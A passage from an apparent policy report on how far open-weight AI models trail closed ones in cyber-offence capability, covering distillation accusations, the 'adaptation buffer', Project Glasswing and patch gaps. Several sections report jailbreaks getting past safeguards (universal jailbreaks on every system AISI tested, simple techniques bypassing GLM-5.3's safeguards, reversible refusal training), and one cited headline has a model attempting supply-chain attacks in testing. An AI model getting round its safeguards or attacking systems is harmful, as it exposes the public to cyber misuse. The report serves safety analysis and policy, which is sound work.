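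That depends on when the six to seven months start. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August points to closed models from January or February 2026, which would put GLM-5.3 at about the level of Opus 4.6. But AISI and CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, so this would be hard to reconcile with the large improvement that Z.ai and the Japanese institute both measured. Counting back from mid-October gives a range from mid-March to mid-April, which includes Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

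The second reading fits the other evidence better. It would make Epoch AI's figure a current lag and GLM-5.3's look-back lag only four or five months. On the first reading, Epoch AI and the other evaluators disagree by about two months over the same model, though part of that disagreement could come from the rule for deciding when two models match.

### Zero Energy and the closed frontier in December

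The best closed models had moved well beyond Mythos Preview by then. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The benchmark can therefore no longer measure how good the best closed models are.

On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route through the network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which in July had been close to completing "The Last Ones" on average, never solved Zero Energy.

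Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence of a high success rate in this test, because a true rate below about 78% would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

The test conditions favoured the models. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also disabled the cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using the same model would not get the same results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

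Zero Energy doesn't provide an estimate of the lag, because the published comparison includes only OpenAI models. It would also be a poor way to measure the lag, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the two Astra models succeeded every time. Results like these can show whether an open-weight model can complete the range, but not how close a failing model is to completing it. Partial progress through the range would be more useful for that.

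Irregular found a more gradual improvement between the same generations of model. On FrontierCyber, its test of finding new vulnerabilities in real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. On the hard challenges, they solved 17% and 39%, and neither solved any in the top category, called Elite. The test can therefore still measure further progress by closed models, and an open-weight model's scores on it would show how much of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra that model had matched.

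### Whether the cyber lag is narrowing

The look-back lags for the strongest open-weight models of summer 2026 are below. Those for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are calculated from the test results and are rougher than AISI's own estimates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it resembles | Look-back lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's scale | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
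| GLM-5.2 (June) | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.6 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | 3.8 to 4.8 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | CyScenarioBench | GPT-5.2 or a later model | Up to about 8 months |

The lag on short tasks and exploit building has been fairly steady at four to five months since spring 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro's five-month lag on AISI's narrow tasks is consistent with this. If AISI's unpublished 2025 estimate of six to ten months is right, the lag fell some time before April. The later tests don't suggest that it is still falling.

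The lag on long attacks is longer and less certain. It appears to fluctuate between about six and eight months, but the estimates come from different tests with few attempts, so the differences between them may be noise.

The current lag varies much more than either. GLM-5.3 cut it to four or five months on exploit building in August. By 5 December it was back to about eight months, unless a newer open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro had already overtaken GLM-5.3. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been ahead for two to three months.

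## Why the lag shrinks or grows

In its December 2025 publication, AISI named three factors that would affect the gap: the computing power and data that frontier training requires, how easily developers of leading open-weight models can get computing power, and whether those developers keep releasing weights. Much of the argument in 2026 has been about a fourth factor, distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Researchers have measured some of the causes but have only argued about others.

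| Cause | Effect on the lag | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training needs more compute | Lengthens it | Measured, though compute figures for closed models are estimates |
| Developers of open-weight models get more compute | Shortens it | Spending gap estimated, effect on the lag argued |
| Developers stop releasing weights | Lengthens it | Can be calculated from published scores |
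| Distillation | Shortens it | Measured in small experiments, but not in months |
| Further training of an existing model | Shortens it | One clear case, GLM-5.3 |
| Closed developers hold back their best models | Makes the published lag too short | A few dates known or assumed |

### Compute and data

Developing frontier models costs far more than following behind them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied and drove most of the progress there. Better methods shared by all developers made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Well below the frontier, the compute needed to reach a modest level of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. If frontier training keeps needing more compute, developers with small budgets will wait longer before they can afford to reach each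 level, and the lag will grow.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI also estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, one-eleventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index.

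General progress in training methods probably explains little of that saving. If the compute needed for a given level fell threefold a year (a rate chosen for illustration), it would fall by a factor of 1.7 in 5.7 months. Other factors would then have to explain a nearly sevenfold saving. Moonshot AI may have been more efficient. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability. Moonshot AI may also have used distillation or prepared more for the tests.

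Developers can copy methods as well as outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. But even a developer that learned a closed model's methods on the day of release would have to train its own model, which might take three months. A four-month lag leaves little time to work out the methods, so trailing developers have probably started working on many of the same ideas before the closed model comes out.

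In April, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the capability gap had stayed roughly constant because the compute gap had not changed much over time. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to chips. Smuggling chips and renting them through the cloud help to narrow the gap. The US Commerce Department is investigating whether Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies have access to advanced American chips, as Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. If they do, public estimates of their compute are too low.

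There is less evidence on data. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that American companies benefit from proprietary information that others can't train on. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that China can build its own data industry easily enough, and that its large technology companies have data as good as their American rivals'. Neither measures how much data affects the lag.

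### Whether developers keep releasing weights

One company's decision about whether to release a model's weights can change the lag. Meta once published the weights of its leading models, but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, almost level with Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. GLM-5.1, probably the best open-weight model at the time, scores 149.9, almost level with GPT-5 from eight months earlier. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, the current lag on this index would have dropped from about eight months to two. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the real drop might have been smaller.

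Companies also change their minds about whether to release models openly. Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases, according to Epoch AI, while Baidu moved towards open ones after the success of DeepSeek-R1. Meta has said it will eventually offer open versions of its new models.

If the leading Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the lag would grow gradually rather than jump, because people would keep the copies they already have. It would keep growing until someone else released a better open-weight model. That could take a while, since Raschka's December comparison put the best American open-weight model 177 days behind the closed frontier.

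### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Developers of closed models rarely expose those probabilities, so the word now usually means training on a stronger model's text output, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

The developer begins by collecting prompts, often about a million of them, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It saves the answers and tries to get the teacher's step-by-step reasoning too, which closed developers usually hide. After throwing out poor answers, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest one token at a time. Training minimises

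*loss = −Σ log p(next token in the teacher's answer | prompt and answer so far)*

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually produced. The student gradually becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert describes this imitation as the start of a long process that includes generating more data, filtering it, and extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and is rewarded when it succeeds. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into an unfamiliar subject, and matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

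Imitation also works poorly on long tasks. A student that makes a mistake can end up in a situation the teacher's examples never covered, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model practice at recovering from its own errors. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* makes this argument and concludes that distillation can bring a student's benchmark scores close to the teacher's without passing on the ability to recover. A student with a 2% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from would finish a 10-step task 82% of the time but a 100-step task only 13% of the time. This could be one reason open-weight models trail further on AISI's cyber ranges than on its narrow tasks, though nobody has tested it there.

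### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the American think tank SCSP.

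The number of exchanges is not very informative without an estimate of how much text they contained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. The last column uses that average for all four companies.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Rough amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 220 billion tokens |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion tokens |
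| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 26 billion tokens |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion tokens |

About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, so three of the four alleged campaigns were large enough to be useful. DeepSeek's looks more like an experiment. The open-weight models closest to the frontier in 2026 came mainly from Moonshot AI and Z.ai. None came from the two companies with the largest alleged campaigns, and Z.ai isn't among the four accused companies. This is evidence against distillation as the main reason for the short lag, although Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected with its own models.

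Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and other technical records. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot AI accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is specific, but Anthropic holds the records and competes with the companies it accuses.

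The US government has also accused Chinese companies of distillation. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, issued a memorandum on distillation in April, which Fudan University describes as part of a new round of technology controls. In July he said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). He also claimed that the company had built an internal platform to switch between access methods and avoid detection, CyberScoop reports. Researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). In September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of industrial-scale campaigns (Moon 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*), and OpenAI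 accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The timing makes the claim about Fable and Kimi K3 doubtful. The dates in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Fable's release in about the second week of June, only five weeks before Kimi K3 became available. Lambert thinks that was too late for Fable to have affected Kimi K3. MiniMax's quick change of target suggests that a developer could still have used Fable near the end of training, but Fable is unlikely to account for much of Kimi K3's ability.

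The fullest Chinese reply came from the Ministry of Commerce. Its spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence, and pointed to the short intervals between American and Chinese releases and to American companies' own distillation of Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about the security company Graphistry's suggestion that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*).

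Some evidence of distillation doesn't depend on American companies. Researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Training on a teacher model's answers can cause such mistakes, but so can training on ordinary web pages that contain chatbot answers. The mistakes also don't show how much the models gained from distillation.

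### How much of the lag distillation removes

Nobody has measured how many months distillation takes off the lag. The closest attempt is Epoch AI's look at how much compute distillation saves, which varies widely by test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the saving in initial training compute was several-fold on science questions and more than a hundredfold on a maths test. Another model, Olmo 3, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. Epoch AI concludes that the evidence weakly suggests a several-fold saving, probably too little to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

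A simple calculation converts such a saving into time. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of *s*, and the compute a developer can effectively bring to bear grows by a factor of *k* each year, then

*months saved = 12 × ln s / ln k*

If a developer's compute quadruples each year and better methods make that compute three times as productive, *k* is 12. A threefold saving then equals 5.3 months of progress, and a fivefold saving equals 7.8 months. On these assumptions, the lag without distillation could be twice as long as the one AISI reports. But the assumptions are only illustrative, and the calculation treats the saving as permanent and available for every skill.

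Several writers think the effect is smaller. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is useful early in training but far from the main driver of Chinese progress, so cutting it off would not greatly hamper developers. Interconnected expects a cutoff to cause a temporary setback, with independent companies affected most. SCSP takes the accusations seriously but accepts that benchmark scores can't separate gains due to distillation from those due to Chinese companies' own engineering.

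### Whether distilled models fall behind on cyber

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a model might do well on general tests but poorly at hacking if its developer trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so those answers would contain plenty of general reasoning and code but few exploits. The model would then catch up faster in general skill than in cyber.

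Kimi K3 fits this pattern. According to SCSP, it scores 158 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 163 for Fable 5. But on ExploitBench it scored less than half as high as the leading closed models. AISI and CAISI had turned off the closed models' safeguards for that test, so they measured abilities that someone distilling those models could hardly have accessed.

The GLM models don't fit the hypothesis. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber than overall. If Graphistry was right that Z.ai distilled the model, the hypothesis predicts the opposite. GLM-5.3 is a clearer counterexample. It matches Kimi K3's score of 60 on the Artificial Analysis index but was far better at building exploits. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai added data and training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Kimi K3 may therefore be weaker only because Moonshot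 AI put less work into cyber.

Mythos Preview provides another rough test, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, so competitors could not easily collect its outputs. GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score about as quickly as GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6, which anyone outside the restricted regions could buy. Z.ai could have learned something from Fable after June, but the classifiers should have blocked most of what it needed for exploits. Blocking cyber answers may make the skill harder to copy, but it doesn't prevent a developer from teaching a model the skill in other ways.

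### Post-training and the cost of catching up

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they train it to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, including reinforcement learning and teaching the model to imitate good answers.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by further post-training GLM-5.2, keeping the same base model and design. It gave the model a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces for attempting tasks. In one, the model had to find out why a machine learning system had slowed down, fix it, and prove that the fix didn't make the results worse. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and scored the attempts.

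Z.ai's staff tried to make the model better at finding vulnerabilities, but its ability to exploit them improved more than they had intended. The model also gained seven points on the Artificial Analysis index. These gains came within about two months of GLM-5.2's release.

This suggests that a developer with a strong base model can sometimes catch up without paying for another pre-training run or waiting months for it to finish. Catching up may still be expensive, because reinforcement learning on long tasks also uses a lot of compute, and Z.ai has not disclosed the training data that outsiders would need to estimate the cost. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so other groups can start from the same model. A well-funded group could have tried to train it for hacking in private, and a lag calculated from published models would not include the result.

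Post-training seems to improve skills more than knowledge. GLM-5.3 answered only 42% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, fewer than some older closed models. So the base model still limits what post-training can achieve, and open models may catch up much more easily in one dangerous skill than in general. Closed developers can use the same methods with about ten times the compute, which could lengthen the lag again.

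### Unreleased models and sudden jumps

A published lag starts from the day a closed model becomes known, but the developer has had the model for longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be about 1.7 months before it announced Mythos Preview. To compare when developers actually achieved a capability, the calculation is

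*lag between finished models = published lag + closed developer's delay − open-weight developer's delay*

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of safety testing. Given the assumed date for Mythos, GLM-5.3's lag behind it on exploit building would therefore be about a month longer than the published dates imply, or somewhat less if Z.ai had also waited before announcing the model. This correction matters most to people worried about what closed developers can do themselves, and less for public misuse, because outsiders can't use an unreleased model.

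A large jump by a closed developer immediately widens the gap in ability, as Mythos Preview did in April. Lags calculated from completed matches don't reflect the jump until an open-weight model catches up.

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, in which a closed developer makes a breakthrough, then others work out the method and reproduce it. On their chosen benchmarks, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first major reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, the models that began the period of capable agents. The researchers say the catch-up time halves with each cycle, but there have been only three cycles, and the researchers picked different benchmarks for each.

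The shorter times may also reflect smaller improvements from one closed model to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest period, compared with 120 days in the period before. A model that improves only slightly on its predecessor is easier to match, so frequent releases can shorten the matching lag even if open-weight developers are progressing no faster.

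## What the lag means for safeguards on closed models

Safeguards on a closed model don't stop someone who can download an equally capable open-weight model and run it privately. The lag therefore limits how long those safeguards can keep a dangerous capability from attackers.

### AISI's argument

AISI's December and July publications together make an argument in four steps:

1. Safeguards on closed models delay misuse.
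2. The delay ends when someone releases the weights of a comparable model.
3. The lag is therefore the longest protection the safeguards can give.
4. Defenders can use the time to prepare.

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent misuse permanently. The cost of developing a model with a given capability has historically fallen fast, so more developers can afford to build one each year. This makes it harder to ensure that they all safeguard their models well. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay the point at which misuse becomes cheap and easy.

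The lag is roughly the longest time that safeguards on a closed model can prevent misuse of its capabilities. Protection can end sooner if attackers get past the safeguards, or if another company sells an equally capable closed model with weaker ones. It can last slightly beyond the release of an equally capable open-weight model, because few criminals own the hardware to run a model with 750 billion parameters. The others can rent access from a hosting company, which may or may not screen their requests.

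### Where the adaptation buffer comes from

AISI calls the time gained from safeguards an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when defenders know of or expect a capability, and ends when malicious users can use it in practice.

The term comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. The notes for the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Helen Toner* credit her with the concept. Part of the idea is older. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling which models developers build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control hinders good uses along with bad ones. The paper proposed putting more effort into adaptation, which it defined as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

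In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that controls can keep a dangerous capability from spreading only for a limited time. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands by controlling chips, weights and access. Toner says such controls can limit who has the most advanced models, because these cost more to train each year and few organisations can afford it. The controls work badly for a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people and become more invasive. Toner proposes accepting that the capability will spread and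 using the time before it does to prepare.

Toner suggests two ways to get more of that time. One is to delay wide availability, which closed developers already do by keeping their weights private. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation can begin before any model has them. In simplified form:

*buffer = warning before the closed model's release + lag + time attackers need to put the open-weight model to use*

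AISI's estimates cover only the lag between closed and open-weight models. Better forecasting could add months to the time available to prepare even if the lag kept shrinking, while a successful attack on a closed model's safeguards could cut that time short.

Toner also warned that the buffer might be too short, or that someone might find a way to make models already released much better at hacking. Something close to that improvement happened in August 2026, when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into the far more dangerous GLM-5.3 by further training alone.

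### Which safeguards survive the release of weights

Most safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model.

| Measure | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in each copy, but people with the weights can often reverse it |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Work only where whoever runs the model chooses to use them |
| Bans and identity checks | Work only on hosted services that apply them |
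| Fixes for newly discovered weaknesses | Don't reach copies that people already have |
| Withdrawing the model | No longer possible |
| Leaving harmful material out of the training data | Stays in each copy, though the evidence that it works is early |

The last measure differs from the rest because it aims to stop the model from learning a harmful skill. AISI reports early evidence that the method can do this while preserving harmless abilities, but says it is unclear how precise or effective it can be in practice. It is probably harder to apply in cyber than in biology, since much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it.

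Hosting companies and businesses can add their own safeguards to an open-weight model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The classifier can help a company stop its customers from misusing a model, but an attacker running a private copy has no reason to install it.

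### How much misuse the safeguards prevent

AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Once an attacker has a working jailbreak, the safeguards therefore do little to reduce the quality of the help.

Safeguards on closed models protect mostly through the effort needed to find a jailbreak. The attack on biological safeguards that took AISI's expert 10 minutes used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour attack on a later system required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. A safeguard that holds up an expert for 7 hours could stop many people who lack the skill or patience, but it would delay a capable team by only a working day.

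That improvement does not extend to all closed models. In AISI's data, general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the effort developers put into defences seemed to matter much more. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent closed models. A model could also be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

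The argument is hard to apply to cyber. AISI's strongest evidence that safeguards are improving comes from biology, for which it has published no lag estimate. It measured the lag most directly in cyber, where it found weaker safeguards in 2025.

Some closed models had much stronger cyber safeguards by 2026. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 would have blocked ordinary customers at the first prompt on all 50 tasks in a test of multi-stage attacks. These results show that the models block plain requests, but not how long a skilled attacker would need to get past the safeguards. Other closed models did worse. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a non-profit,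 found several hundred universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker can pick whichever closed model is easiest to jailbreak. If two models are equally good at hacking and one takes 10 minutes to jailbreak, the 7 hours needed for the other do little to protect the public. So one developer with weak safeguards can give attackers a capability before any open-weight model has it.

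### What a shorter lag costs

A simple model shows how the lag and the quality of safeguards combine:

*protection = L × s × h*

Here *L* is the lag in months, *s* is the share of misuse that the safeguards prevent, and *h* is the harm that preventing all misuse would avoid each month. The two lags below are the midpoints of AISI's ranges for the cyber lag for 2025 and 2026. The other numbers are invented, because nobody has measured *s* or *h*.

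| Scenario | Lag (months) | Share of misuse prevented | Harm per month | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 2026, with only the lag changed | 5.5 | 50% | 10 | 27.5 |
| 2026, with better safeguards | 5.5 | 80% | 10 | 44 |
| 2026, with a more dangerous capability | 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 55 |

The shorter lag cuts the protected time by 31%. To offset that, a developer that prevents 50% of misuse would have to prevent 73%. That looks achievable for a developer with weak safeguards, given how widely AISI's results vary, but a developer that already prevents 80% could not make up the loss even by preventing all misuse.

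The value of the protection would also recover if the harm at stake each month rose by 45%. That is plausible, because at AISI's slower estimate of progress, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete nearly triples in a year. Each month of delay would then be worth more because it would hold back more dangerous capabilities, but the public wouldn't necessarily be safer, since those capabilities would become available when the delay ended.

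In the model, harm would be the same every month, but criminals usually need time to learn a new tool. If the harm from unrestricted access would instead start at zero and grow steadily, total protection would be proportional to the square of the lag. Shortening the lag from 8 months to 5.5 would then cut protection by 53%, because the months lost are the last ones, when safeguards would prevent the most harm.

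The formula also counts only harm avoided during the lag. Software that defenders repair in that time stays repaired, so if they use the lag well, it could be worth much more than the formula implies.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start in April 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, instead of selling the model to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The head start lasted four to five months for exploit building, until GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in August.

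Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, by Anthropic's count, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October, The Hacker News reports. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate may be too high, since partners who had found a lot were probably more likely to reply.

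Outsiders know much less about how many flaws the partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public records do not include repairs that a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes after finding a flaw in its own product. Those records cover only flaws Anthropic itself has looked for in open-source software. The figures for 2 November come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and the last figure is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

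| Stage | Flaws | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 37,966 | 2 November |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 | 2 November |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | 2 November |
| Disclosed | 5,087 | 2 November |
| Marked as fixed | 217 | 2 November |
| Confirmed as patched | 629 | Reported 30 November |

The security company VulnCheck noted in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had recorded only 15 of the 217 fixes since September. So when GLM-5.3 came out, the public record showed only about 200 fixes.

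The real number of fixes was probably higher than 217. The count rose to 629 within four weeks, after only 15 fixes in the previous two months. It seems more likely that Anthropic found repairs maintainers had already made without telling the company than that patching sped up so sharply. Even at 629, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the disclosed flaws.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company can't check the model's findings by hand as fast as the model produces them. Reviewers checked 1,368 candidates between 26 August and 2 November, or about 20 a day. At that rate, the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years.

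At 20 reviews a day, shortening the lag by 2.5 months means about 1,500 fewer reviewed candidates, which is less than 5% of the backlog. Adding reviewers and giving maintainers more funding would help much more than restoring the lag to its 2025 length. This applies only to Anthropic's work on open-source software, because a large company repairing its own products may be much faster.

Anthropic responded to the backlog with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans the software of projects that sign up. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the work of validating reports to maintainers. It says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received. Anthropic, by contrast, counts 94% of reviewed candidates as valid.

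VulnCheck also argues that the findings are underwhelming. It traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of this year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. This is weak evidence that the flaws were unimportant, because the project aimed to fix flaws before anyone exploited them, and success would also produce a low number. But it does suggest that counting flaws is a poor way to measure how much harm the project prevented.

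None of these figures covers the wider preparation that Toner had in mind, such as training critical infrastructure operators or planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack. That work doesn't require access to an unreleased model, so it could continue whatever happened to the lag.

### The delay between publishing a fix and delivering it

Open-source projects often publish a software fix before it reaches users' devices, which gives attackers a chance to learn about the flaw while most people are still exposed. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap.

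In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 used this gap to successfully attack every version released between 17 September and 26 October (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The attacks cost about $1,000 per version, but preparation brought the total research bill to more than $100,000, or over $16,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker who had paid for the preparation once could keep using it. Around $100,000 spent on Google Chrome produced no successful attack.

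The experiment shows a weakness in the plan to find and fix as many flaws as possible during the buffer. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, each published fix can briefly help attackers too. Projects working through a backlog of AI-found flaws will publish many fixes, so they need to deliver them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now issue weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow, because GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

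### GLM-5.3's safeguards

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful protection against misuse, and that this significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious users.

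Anthropic competes with Z.ai, chose the tests and compared the result with its own product, so the contrast with Claude deserves some caution. The tests also used only simple techniques, and AISI has shown that experts with enough time can break well-defended models.

Other evaluators support the finding that GLM models have weak safeguards. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 against browsers and met no refusals or blocks from Z.ai or any other company hosting it. The US government's CAISI gave a milder assessment, calling GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

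The exact bypass rate for GLM-5.3's safeguards matters less than it would for a closed model. Even if the model had refused every harmful request in Anthropic's tests, a determined attacker could probably have reversed its refusal training in a private copy. Better safeguards would mainly have stopped casual misuse and misuse through hosted services. Those are still worth stopping, since most people who use a model this large will not run it on their own hardware.

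Blog Donweb's article *GLM-5.3* reports Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence that the monthly harm was smaller than many feared, at least at first. But investigators often need months to work out who carried out an attack, and may never learn which model the attackers used.

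### Open models as tools for defenders

Defenders can download open-weight models too. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their own systems.

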